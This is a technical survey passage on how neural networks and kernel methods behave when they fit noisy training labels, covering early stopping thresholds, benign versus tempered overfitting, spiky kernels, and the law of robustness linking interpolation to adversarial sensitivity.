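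Half the labels is far more than the 2.8% that the theorem allows for ten classes on a line. But this network has a separate output for each digit, so wrong labels can't move a prediction into a class between the correct one and the wrong one. The correct label also remains by far the most common. The replacement labels are random digits, so one in ten is correct, and with half the labels replaced, about 55% of the images of a digit still have the correct label and about 5% have each wrong one.

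A network's gradients on real images have a structure similar to the one in the theorem, although the images form looser clusters. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and automobiles, Li and colleagues computed the table of gradients for a residual network with about 270,000 parameters. Only 10 to 20 of its singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, both before and after training. The network therefore learns quickly along a few directions and slowly along thousands of others.

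Networks sometimes learn wrong labels before correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 after replacing some of the sums with wrong ones. Early in training, accuracy rose sooner on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. The theorem does not apply to these data because they have no clusters. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and changing either number changes the answer. But Liu and Lu saw the same order in a three-layer network on MNIST, where clusters are more plausible. Both experiments used all the examples in every training step, and Liu and Lu suggest that wrong labels can then produce a larger gradient per example. The difference in speed was not drastic.

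### Deep networks that gain nothing from stopping

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, asked whether training to the end harms large networks at all. They trained networks on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, made up of 2,800 cats labelled 1, 2,800 dogs labelled −1, and 1,400 automobiles randomly labelled 1 or −1. Since the automobile labels follow no pattern, a network can fit them only by memorising. During training, they recorded how many automobile labels the network got wrong and its error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

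The simplest network had fixed random filters and a trainable output layer. The others were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. The networks with trainable filters trained for 1,500 passes, without data augmentation or weight decay.

For the network with fixed filters and the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as they fitted the automobiles' labels, as the usual account predicts. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every automobile's label, and it hardly rose afterwards. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesize that large, deep image classifiers with competitive test performance do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are random.

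The pattern persisted with the cross-entropy loss, data augmentation and a falling learning rate, and with different optimisers and batch sizes. For one residual network, they also varied the share of randomly labelled images up to 80%. Automobiles are a separate class, so a network might fit their random labels without affecting how it classifies cats and dogs. They therefore also ran a test with the random labels on cats and dogs instead. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks still reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels, although for some of them the error then rose visibly.

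Interpolation requires the squared training loss to reach zero, which is stricter than classifying every training example correctly. After 1,500 passes the loss was still above zero and falling, so the experiment does not show what happens at interpolation.

In other experiments, fitting wrong labels did harm deep networks. It badly hurt the MNIST network that Li and colleagues trained, which was of similar size relative to its data. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, trained an 18-layer residual network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes, with half the labels wrong. The network learned the general structure first, and its test performance got worse as it memorised the wrong labels.

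The amount of mislabelling may explain the difference. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová gave random labels to a fifth of the cats and dogs, half of these labels were right by chance, so only about 10% of all labels were wrong. In their tests with up to 80% random labels, they gave the random labels to automobiles and labelled every cat and dog correctly. Their hypothesis is still untested on data where a large share of the images to be classified have wrong labels.

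In practice, choosing when to stop usually requires a validation set with correct labels. Bathula and Joshi looked for a stopping signal in the training data alone. They measured the effective rank of the examples' last-layer gradients, which is how many directions those gradients spread over. The rank rose while the network memorised wrong labels and fell once the network had fitted them. In several settings the rise began before test performance dropped. But they identified the start of the rise only after the run ended, so this is not yet a stopping rule.

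### Rules and facts

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a model to show that interpolation can be the best point of training. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) had introduced the model a few months earlier. Each of the n inputs x is a random vector with d coordinates. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of w⋆ · x for a hidden vector w⋆. With probability ε, the label is a random sign, which they call a fact. The name comes from tasks in which exceptions, such as a language's irregular verbs, are worth remembering.

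The training data do not mark which labels are facts. Half of the random signs agree with the rule by chance, so the data look as if someone had flipped each label with probability ε/2. Farné and colleagues measure both the learner's errors on the facts and its errors in applying the rule to new inputs. Only the error on new inputs matters for early stopping.

The learner is gradient flow with a fixed kernel. The kernel is a function ψ(z) of the inner product z of two inputs, scaled so that z is 1 for an input with itself. In the limit where n and d grow in proportion, the errors depend on only two features of ψ:

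μ₁² = ψ′(0) and μ⋆² = ψ(1) − ψ(0) − ψ′(0).

The first measures the linear part of the kernel and the second the part from higher powers of z. For random inputs, as in the power series for H∞, the higher powers matter only on the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Apart from a constant term that does not affect the errors, this matrix is therefore

K ≈ μ₁²C + μ⋆²I,

where C is the table of inner products and I the identity matrix. The term μ⋆²I lets training fit each label separately. It has almost no direct effect on a new input, whose inner products with the training inputs are all small, so the kernel can store exceptions where new inputs rarely meet them.

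The stored exceptions still affect predictions on new inputs indirectly. Substituting this K into the formula for kernel regression shows that the fitted function predicts on new inputs like a linear model trained by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, here with strength μ⋆²/μ₁², to the squared loss. Kernel regression can therefore fit every label exactly and still make the same predictions on new inputs as a linear model that does not fit many of the wrong labels.

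### The threshold for early stopping

Ridge regression works best when the penalty matches the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. A linear function can explain at most 2(1 − ε)²/π of the labels' variance. The rest acts as noise, so the best penalty is π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1. Stopping early supplies some of the missing regularisation if the kernel's built-in penalty is smaller than this, but otherwise it can only add regularisation that isn't needed.

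Boncoraglio and Zdeborová turned this into an exact boundary for the whole course of training. Define

**c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).**

If μ₁/μ⋆ is at most c(ε), the test error falls throughout training and is lowest at interpolation. If μ₁/μ⋆ is larger, the test error eventually rises, and stopping at the right time gives a lower error than training to interpolation. The boundary does not depend on the ratio of n to d or on the size of the random starting function.

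When ε = 0.1, about 5% of the labels are wrong and (1 − ε)² = 0.81, so π/(2 × 0.81) ≈ 1.939 and c(0.1) = 1/√0.939 ≈ 1.03. The threshold c(ε) falls to 0.83 at ε = 0.2 and 0.44 at ε = 0.5, so more kernels benefit from stopping early as the noise increases.

The proof compares how much signal and noise each eigenvector of C adds to the predictions on new inputs. Training fits the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues last. Above the threshold, these eigenvectors have the highest ratio of noise to signal, so fitting them fully makes the predictions worse. Below the threshold, they have the lowest ratio, and fitting them fully improves the predictions.

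The formula also applies to infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks whose outputs start at zero. For H∞, ψ′(0) is 1/4 and ψ(1) is 1/2, which makes μ₁ and μ⋆ equal. The result depends on which layer trains:

| Weights trained | μ₁/μ⋆ | Share of random labels above which stopping helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer only | 1.00 | 11.4% |
| Both layers | 1.21 | 3.4% |
| Output layer only | 1.66 | 0% |

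With 10% random labels, a network that trains only its hidden layer therefore does best when trained until it fits every training label exactly, while one that trains only its output layer always benefits from stopping early. Even without random labels, the output-layer network's built-in penalty is too small, because a linear function cannot reproduce the sign of w⋆ · x exactly.

The gain from stopping early can be small. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot it for a kernel with μ₁/μ⋆ of about 0.73, for which the threshold is 26% random labels. Above that level, stopping at the best time lowers the test error by a few tenths of a percentage point. In simulations with other settings, however, the test error rose substantially late in training.

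A kernel exactly at the threshold has a lower test error at interpolation than any other kernel of this type has at any point in training. For ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input coordinate, Farné and colleagues put this error at 20.84%, compared with 20.08% for the best possible method. Kernels above the threshold can match the 20.84% with an explicit ridge penalty, but they then no longer interpolate the labels, while early stopping comes close to that error but never reaches it.

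Below the threshold, stopping early does not improve the predictions, but they can still be poor. For example, the kernel of an extremely deep ReLU network has μ₁/μ⋆ close to zero, so training to the end is optimal even though the kernel learns almost nothing of the rule.

### Where the two theories disagree

The theories measure success on different inputs. Li and colleagues require the network to predict the right class for every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples. An interpolating network fails this test because it reproduces their wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová count only errors on new inputs, which in high dimensions almost never lie close to a training input. Someone who wants to find and correct wrong labels in a dataset therefore has to stop training before the network fits them, but may not need to if they only want predictions for new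 inputs.

Li and colleagues also prove that the stopped network predicts the right classes, but this doesn't imply that further training makes it misclassify new inputs. In the cluster of 100 examples with 10 wrong labels, a new input might have a kernel value of 0.49 with every training example. Even after infinite training time, the fitted kernel model gives this input an output of 0.80, because the effects of the individual deviations cancel. Only inputs unusually close to a mislabelled example get the wrong class.

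The data also differ. In a tight cluster, the small eigenvalues approach zero as r shrinks, so the weights must move further and further to fit the wrong labels. The Rules-and-Facts model has no clusters, and its term μ⋆²I keeps all the eigenvalues near or above μ⋆², so the weights can fit an exception without such large movements.

Real images match neither set of assumptions. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that their boundary still holds when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as long as the rule's direction is random relative to those directions. The boundary may shift if the rule lines up with the directions of greatest variation. Arora and colleagues found that true image labels do tend to align with the kernel's leading eigenvectors. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová ran kernel gradient flow on cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles, stopping early clearly helped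 some kernels and hardly helped others. This agrees qualitatively with the theory but does not test the value of the threshold.

The model also does not explain why large, deep networks would behave like a kernel at or below the threshold. Its kernel is fixed, whereas a deep network's features change during training. To study such learned features, Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a similar set of images, froze all layers except the last, and refitted that layer with ridge penalties of different strengths. At the penalty with the lowest test error, a readout from random two-layer features no longer reproduced many of the automobiles' labels, while a readout from the features of a trained four-layer network still reproduced all of them.

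Training had thus produced features with the same useful property as the best kernel, but the experiment does not show how, or whether depth was the cause. Existing theory does not explain this either. According to Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, all analyses that follow shallow networks as they learn features from noisy labels find that test error eventually rises.

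## What fitting every noisy label does to predictions on new inputs

After a very wide network has fitted every label, it predicts k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y on a new input x, provided that its output started at zero and its kernel stayed fixed. Because this formula is linear in the labels y, the prediction is the sum of what the network would predict if trained on the noise-free labels and what it would predict if trained on the noise alone. The second term is the effect of fitting the noise, and it shrinks to zero as the dataset grows for some kernels but not for others.

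### The interpolant of smallest norm

Many functions fit all n training labels. Kernel regression returns the one with the smallest norm. A function's norm is the shortest distance the weights must move to produce it in the network's linear approximation.

To see why, suppose another function also fits the labels, and let h be its difference from the kernel predictor. Both functions fit, so h(xᵢ) = 0 at every training input xᵢ. Under the inner product that defines the norm, ⟨h, k(xᵢ, ·)⟩ = h(xᵢ), so h is perpendicular to each function k(xᵢ, ·). The kernel predictor is a weighted sum of these functions, so it is also perpendicular to h. The other function's squared norm is therefore the kernel predictor's squared norm plus that of h. The kernel predictor's squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y, the quantity in Arora and colleagues' bound.

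For common kernels, such as the Laplace kernel e^(−c‖x − x′‖), the norm measures how rough a function is. A larger c makes the Laplace kernel narrower. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, write its squared norm in odd dimensions d as a weighted sum of the squared sizes of the function and its derivatives up to order (d + 1)/2. The ReLU NTK on the sphere typically has a norm of the same type. Lazy training ends at roughly the smoothest function that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. Because this function is smooth, its predictions are also wrong for some distance around each mislabeled input.

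### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of noisy examples goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, and tempered if it approaches a higher, finite value. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, rises to that of random guessing.

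All three occur when fitting a curve to points on a line whose labels contain noise of variance σ²:

- A weighted average of all the labels, with weights 1/|x − xᵢ|, is benign. At a training input the weight is infinite, so the average returns that input's label. Elsewhere, the nearest example's share of the total weight falls roughly as 1/ln n, and the noise slowly averages out.
- Joining neighbouring points with straight lines is tempered. At a fraction t of the way between two points, the noise has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ². This averages 2σ²/3, however many points there are.
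- A polynomial of degree n − 1 through n points is catastrophic, because its swings between the points grow with n.

In classification, the simplest tempered method is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose there are two classes and a fraction p of the training labels are wrong. As n grows, the closest example gets so close that it almost always has the same true label as the new input. Its recorded label is wrong with probability p, so the error against the true labels tends to p. More data cannot remove this error, because each prediction still depends on a single training label. If the test labels are equally noisy, the error tends to 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.1 that is 18%, against 10% for a classifier that always predicts the true label.

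Straight-line interpolation of labels 1 and −1 gives the same result. If two neighbouring labels are both wrong, the sign is wrong on the whole segment between them. If only one is wrong, the sign is wrong on half the segment. The expected share of the segment with the wrong sign is therefore p² + p(1 − p) = p.

Mallinar and colleagues found similar behaviour in trained networks. They trained a wide residual network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping various fractions of the labels. The test error rose with the fraction of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, the plot of test error against the fraction of flipped labels approached a line with slope one, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule. Networks they stopped training early came close to benign behaviour. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found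 little or no gain from stopping large, deep networks early, but they did not test how the error changes as the dataset grows.

### How weak directions absorb noise

Fitting noise does little harm if the noise ends up in features that hardly affect predictions on new inputs. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for the shortest weight vector that fits all the labels.

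Suppose each input has a few strong coordinates with variance 1 and N weak ones with a small variance ε, all independent. If N is much larger than n, the weak parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, so they add about Nε to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix and almost nothing to the other entries. This acts as a ridge penalty, like the term μ⋆²I in the Rules-and-Facts model. The strong coordinates receive roughly the weights that ridge regression would give them, and the weights on the weak coordinates fit the remaining error at each training input. Each of these errors changes the prediction on a new input by about 1/√N of its size, with a random sign. Together, the n errors add a variance of about σ²n/N to the prediction.

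The general result allows any list of variances s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … in perpendicular directions. It uses two effective ranks, which both count the directions beyond the k-th but give less weight to very weak ones:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} sᵢ) / s_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} sᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} sᵢ².

If N directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal N. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. The directions up to k* count as strong. If k* is less than a certain fraction of n, the noise adds an expected error of

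**σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})**

apart from constant factors, and the bound holds in both directions. If k* is larger, the excess error is at least a constant times σ². Overfitting is benign if k*/n and n/R_{k*} both go to zero and r₀/n does too. The last condition keeps the built-in penalty from shrinking the true signal along with the noise.

For example, a dataset might have 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and a million weak directions with variance 0.00001. Then k* = 10, because r₁₀ is a million while the earlier effective ranks are at most 20. The noise term is 10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000, so fitting every noisy label adds about 0.011σ². The built-in penalty is Nε = 10. The strong coordinates contribute about 1,000 each, so the penalty shrinks their weights by only about 1%.

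Suppose the variances follow a power law, sᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1. Then r_k is about k/(α − 1), so k* is proportional to n and k*/n never becomes small. For an infinite list of variances that stays the same as n grows, Bartlett and colleagues find that, among variances of the form i^(−α) · ln^(−β)(i + 1), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. These variances decay barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. The conditions for benign overfitting are much easier to meet if the number of directions is finite at each n but grows faster than n.

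The theorem does not apply directly to the NTK. It requires the coordinates to be independent after a suitable rotation, but a kernel's features are all functions of the same d input coordinates. Bartlett and colleagues point out this limitation of their theorem.

### What the kernel's eigenvalues predict

Mallinar and colleagues used a formula from statistical physics that ignores this dependence. Kernel regression is linear regression on a list of features, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and sᵢ is now the i-th eigenvalue. Choose κ so that the numbers ℓᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) add up to n. Each ℓᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well n examples determine the weight of feature i. For large n, the test error, including the noise in the test labels, is then about

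σ² · n / (n − Σᵢ ℓᵢ²).

For a power law sᵢ = i^(−α), replacing the sums by integrals gives Σℓᵢ² = n(1 − 1/α), so the test error tends to ασ² as n grows. Fitting the noise therefore adds (α − 1)σ² to the error, and more data doesn't remove it. If the eigenvalues fall faster than any power, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, the error grows without limit. With a fixed ridge penalty, the error falls to σ² for either kind of kernel.

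The ReLU NTK on the sphere and the Laplace kernel both have α = (d + 1)/d, where d is the dimension of the surface that the data fill. The excess error is then σ²/d. By this estimate, a wide ReLU network that fits every noisy label shows tempered overfitting in any fixed dimension, and the excess error shrinks as the dimension grows.

In one dimension, the estimate gives an excess error of σ² for the Laplace kernel, but the exact value approaches 2σ²/3 as n grows, because the interpolant approaches straight lines between neighbouring points. The estimate treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian random variables, but on a line they are waves, which this describes poorly. In experiments with Gaussian features, Mallinar and colleagues found errors close to ασ² with only 1,024 examples.

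Nearly all predicted classes can be correct even when the squared error is tempered. Suppose the true label is 1 everywhere and 10% of the labels are flipped to −1. The average label is then 0.8 and σ² is 0.36. In ten dimensions, the estimated excess error is 0.036, so the predictions typically deviate from 0.8 by about 0.19, and nearly all have the right sign. The networks in the classification experiments did much worse. Their error rate on new inputs was about equal to the fraction of training labels that were flipped. Mallinar and colleagues regard the slope of this relationship as an open theoretical question.

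### Proofs for a fixed dimension

Rakhlin and Zhai proved that interpolation with the Laplace kernel is not benign in any fixed odd dimension. With high probability, the excess error stays above a positive constant no matter how large the training set is. This holds for every kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data.

The proof covers every kernel width by treating wide and narrow kernels separately. With n training inputs in d dimensions, neighbouring inputs are about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is at least about this wide, the fitted function is too smooth to return quickly to the true signal after fitting a wrong label, so it stays wrong in a ball of radius about n^(−1/d) around most training inputs. Each ball has a volume of about 1/n and there are about n of them, so together they fill a fixed share of the space. If the kernel is much narrower, the function drops towards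 zero between the training inputs and doesn't match the true signal there.

Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, extended this to a large class of kernels that depend only on x − x′, including the Gaussian and Cauchy kernels. They place the inputs on a regular grid, which allows an exact formula for the error. On a circle with N evenly spaced points, waves with frequencies i, i + N, i + 2N and so on take the same values at every grid point. The interpolant divides the noise at frequency i among all these waves in proportion to the kernel's strengths G at their frequencies. The noise then adds

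σ² × the average over i of (ΣG²)/(ΣG)²,

where both sums run over the frequencies that look the same on the grid. If many of these waves share the noise evenly, the ratio is small, because they cancel each other between the grid points. If a single wave dominates, the ratio is close to 1. For a wide Laplace kernel, G falls as one over the square of the frequency and the average comes to 2/3, which matches the straight lines.

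The ratio can never exceed 1, so on a regular grid noise adds at most σ² to the error for any kernel, and even the Gaussian kernel cannot overfit catastrophically. The Gaussian kernel's error did grow without limit in Mallinar and colleagues' experiments, but their inputs were random points on a sphere. Whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic can therefore depend on how regularly the inputs are spaced.

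In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved the corresponding result for the ReLU NTK. It covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth whose biases start at zero, with inputs on part of a sphere of fixed dimension at least 2. If training brings the squared error on the training labels below the noise variance σ² by a constant fraction, the test error does not approach the best possible as n grows. The network need not fit the labels exactly, so the result also covers training that stops early but not early enough. A second theorem covers inputs on the whole sphere and noise whose variance differs between inputs. After enough training, the expected excess error is at least a constant times the smallest noise variance, for every n.

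These theorems show that wide ReLU networks do not overfit benignly in a fixed dimension. They give only lower bounds, so they do not show that the overfitting is tempered. The support for tempered overfitting comes from the approximate formula and from experiments.

### Why high dimension helps

The lower bounds get weaker as the dimension d grows. In Beaglehole and colleagues' setting, the constant in the bound on the noise term falls exponentially with d, while Mallinar and colleagues' estimate for random inputs falls only as 1/d.

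A grid of n points in d dimensions has n^(1/d) points along each coordinate. With a million points in two dimensions, that is 1,000 per coordinate, so a kernel has to be very narrow to keep the noise at one point from affecting its neighbours. In ten dimensions, there are only about 4 per coordinate. If d grows faster than log n, the number per coordinate stays bounded and the kernel never has to become narrow, so it can average over the signal without spreading the noise.

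Rakhlin and Zhai contrast their result with a theorem of Liang and Rakhlin, which shows that kernel interpolation can predict well without an explicit penalty when n and d grow at similar rates and the data meet certain conditions. One reason is the curvature of the kernel function, which plays the role of μ⋆²I. Montanari and Zhong proved a similar result for finite two-layer networks. In high dimensions, the smallest-norm interpolant in the network's linear approximation has about the same test error as ridge regression on low-degree polynomials. The high-degree part of the activation function contributes to the ridge penalty.

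In high-dimensional linear regression, the harm from fitting noisy labels can persist however large the dataset becomes. Hastie, Montanari and co-authors studied the smallest-norm solution when the number of features is γ times the number of examples and both grow. For independent features of equal variance and γ > 1, label noise of variance σ² adds σ²/(γ − 1) to the expected squared error on new inputs. That is 10σ² at γ = 1.1 and 0.1σ² at γ = 11. The noise term disappears only if γ grows without bound.

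A kernel can also predict poorly because it cannot learn the true rule, even if it handles noise well. When n is a fixed multiple of d, the kernel in the Rules-and-Facts model learns only a linear function of the input. Haas and colleagues note that kernels that depend only on distances and angles can learn only a limited class of functions in high dimensions.

### Adding spikes to a kernel

Haas and colleagues also showed that benign overfitting is possible in any fixed dimension with a suitably designed kernel. They add a narrow spike of height ρ to an ordinary kernel k:

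k(x, x′) + ρ · e^(−‖x − x′‖/γ).

If γ is much smaller than the distances between training inputs, the spike adds ρ to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. A typical new input is too far from every training input for the spikes to matter, so the prediction there is

k(x)ᵀ(K + ρI)⁻¹y,

which is ridge regression with the ordinary kernel. At a training input, the spike raises or lowers the output to match the label exactly. The spikes play the same role as the weak directions in linear regression.

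They proved that the test error approaches the best possible if ρ shrinks slowly enough and γ quickly enough as n grows. For sufficiently smooth target functions, the error falls at the best possible rate apart from a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires extremely narrow spikes. For 1,000 examples in two dimensions, γ must be at most about 0.00006, while neighbouring inputs are about 0.03 apart. The fitted function is therefore very steep near the training inputs, so small changes to an input there can change the output a lot.

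This does not contradict the negative results, which apply to functions whose norm under an ordinary kernel is at most a constant times that of the smoothest interpolant. Under the spiky kernel, sharp peaks add little to the norm, so the smallest-norm interpolant is much rougher.

The same idea works for networks, where a small, fast wave in the activation function produces the spike in the NTK. In one experiment, Haas and colleagues replaced the ReLU with approximately

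ReLU(z) + 0.014 · sin(100z + π/4).

Haas and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. An ordinary ReLU network fitted the points with a smooth curve and predicted badly. The network with the added wave also fitted the points, and its test error was nearly optimal. When they removed the wave from the trained network and kept its weights, the spikes disappeared and the smooth part of the function remained. The experiment confirms the mechanism on a tiny dataset. They say it remains unclear how to choose activation functions for more complex networks and data.

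### Noise that a model stores and noise that it expresses

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) describes benign overfitting in terms that apply to any learning method for classification. It separates the noise a trained model retains from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs.

Storage is the number of bits of information that the trained model holds about the training labels, beyond what the inputs already reveal. Anyone with an interpolating model and the training inputs can recover all the labels. Every interpolator, whether it predicts well or badly on new inputs, therefore stores exactly n · H bits of label noise, where H is the average randomness in one label given its input.

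The expressed information V(x) is the entropy of the predictions at a new input x when we train the method repeatedly, each time on a fresh sample. It is zero if the predictions always agree and 1 bit if two classes each come up half the time.

In Nikolaou's main example, each input consists of a number z from 0 to 7 and 16 random bits unrelated to the label. The true label is 1 if z is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Noise flips it with probability 0.2 when z is even and 0.1 when z is odd, so H is about 0.595 bits and even a perfect classifier has an error of 15%. With 4,096 training examples, every interpolator stores about 2,440 bits of noise.

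Nikolaou constructs a method for this task, called memorize-and-smooth, that stores all the training examples in a table. If a new input is in the table, the method returns the stored label. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the roughly 512 training examples with the same z, so a few wrong labels cannot change the outcome. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 1% of new inputs are in the table. The method therefore reproduces the wrong training labels but almost never returns them for new inputs.

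The table compares it with four standard methods, all of which fit the training labels almost perfectly. Excess error is the error rate minus 15 percentage points.

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Decision tree, full depth | 0.660 | 0.131 |

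All the noise that the nearest-neighbour rule stores appears in its predictions. Its prediction on a new input behaves like a fresh noisy label, and Nikolaou proves that the rule's expressed information tends to H as n grows.

For two classes, an exact formula connects V to the excess error. A method loses accuracy at an input either because its prediction varies between training samples or because its most common prediction is wrong. If the most common prediction is right everywhere, the excess error is at most half the average V, so it goes to zero if the expressed information does. Otherwise it may not, because a method that always gives the same wrong answer at an input also has V = 0 there. For real-valued predictions, a related quantity applied to smallest-norm linear regression gives exactly the noise term that Bartlett and colleagues bound with their effective ranks.

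The distinction helps explain why bounds based on the information in the weights fail for noisy labels. The noise stored in any interpolator's weights is enough to keep these bounds large. Nikolaou also proves that V is closely related to older measures of how much predictions vary between training sets. V cannot be used to predict which networks will express little noise, because measuring it requires training more than once.

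V also changes with model size when storage does not. Nikolaou fitted 512 examples, a fifth of them mislabelled, using networks with fixed random ReLU features and a trained output layer. The excess error was 0.034 with 64 features, which were too few to fit every label exactly. It peaked at 0.33 with 528 features and fell to 0.099 with 4,096. V followed the same pattern, at 0.26, 0.98 and 0.57 bits. This rise and fall around the point where the model can just fit the data is called double descent. A small ridge penalty removed the peak.

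Benigni and Paquette's eigenvalue formula suggests why two-layer networks in the NTK regime should show the same peak. As the number of weights falls towards the number of examples, the lowest eigenvalues approach zero, so K⁻¹ greatly amplifies any noise along their eigenvectors. Benigni and Paquette do not prove a result about noisy labels, and they describe double descent as an open problem for general networks with many layers.

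More data can increase the noise that a network expresses. On the task with z and the 16 irrelevant bits, Nikolaou also trained an ordinary network with 512 hidden neurons until it interpolated. Going from 256 to 4,096 examples raised the network's excess error from 0.051 to 0.075 and its expressed information from 0.35 to 0.47 bits.

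## Fitted noise and sensitivity to small changes in the input

Even if fitting wrong labels barely raises a network's average test error, a typical input may lie close to a point where one of those labels changes the prediction. An attacker may be able to move the input to that point with a change too small to alter its true class. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example.

### Steep slopes and adversarial error

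As noted earlier, fitting the labels 1 and −1 on two inputs a distance r apart forces a slope of at least 2/r somewhere between them. The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is its steepest slope anywhere. If f(x) = 1 and L = 5, no change to x shorter than 0.2 can turn the output negative, so a small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness. But new inputs may almost never fall where the function is steep, so a large constant does not prove that typical inputs are fragile.

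Adversarial error measures how sensitive a classifier is to small changes in typical inputs. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the probability that a new input has some point within distance r that the classifier labels wrongly. At r = 0, this is the ordinary test error.

The two errors can differ greatly, as in the earlier example of benign overfitting in linear regression, which had 1,000 examples and a million weak directions with variance 0.00001. If the label noise has variance σ², the vector of weights on the weak directions has length about 10σ. The weak part of a new input has length about 3.2 but is nearly perpendicular to this vector, so it changes the prediction by only about 0.03σ. A deliberate change of the same length along the vector shifts the prediction by about 32σ. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for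 Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that benign overfitting of noise can make the adversarial risk grow very large even when the true function is robust.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. They make three main assumptions:

- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise. Their variance for a given input averages σ² > 0.
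- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant on most of them. If a bounded function has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that it differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Uniform random points on the unit sphere satisfy this, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The model has p parameters, whose size grows at most polynomially with n and d, and its outputs change at a bounded rate as the parameters change.

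If d is also large enough, then with high probability every function in the class with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε satisfies

**Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),**

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For random signs fitted exactly, σ and ε are both 1. Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded then takes about nd parameters, or d times as many as interpolation alone usually needs. The law does not apply to training that stops before the error falls below σ², and Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping as a way to avoid it.

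The network with 2n + d weights that Zhang and colleagues constructed by hand is an extreme case of a small network with steep slopes, because all its neurons project the input onto the same direction. For 50,000 random points on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, neighbouring projections are typically about a millionth apart. The slope between two neighbours with opposite labels is therefore about two million, while √(nd/p) is about 39.

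### Counting functions

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random signs and the function fits them exactly. Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before the data are drawn, and suppose its mean is at least zero. An output of −1 is then at least 1 below the mean, and isoperimetry bounds the probability of such a deviation by about e^(−d/(2cL²)). About n/2 examples have the label −1, so f fits all of them with probability at most about e^(−nd/(4cL²)). If the mean is negative, the same argument applies to the label 1.

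Now take a class of N such functions. The probability that at least one of them fits the data is at most N times as large, so it is tiny unless

L ≥ ½ √(nd/(c ln N)).

A model with p bounded parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but a fine grid of parameter values approximates them all. The logarithm of the number of grid points is p up to a logarithmic factor, which gives the law. The argument requires noisy labels because a smooth function that matched the true rule could fit clean labels at any sample size.

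The bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are usually more than 1 apart, so one can place a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training input. The sum of the bumps fits every label, has a bounded Lipschitz constant, and takes n(d + 1) numbers to specify. But this construction stores the training data directly, so it doesn't show that gradient descent on a neural network with nd parameters finds a smooth function.

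### Which weights and inputs the law covers

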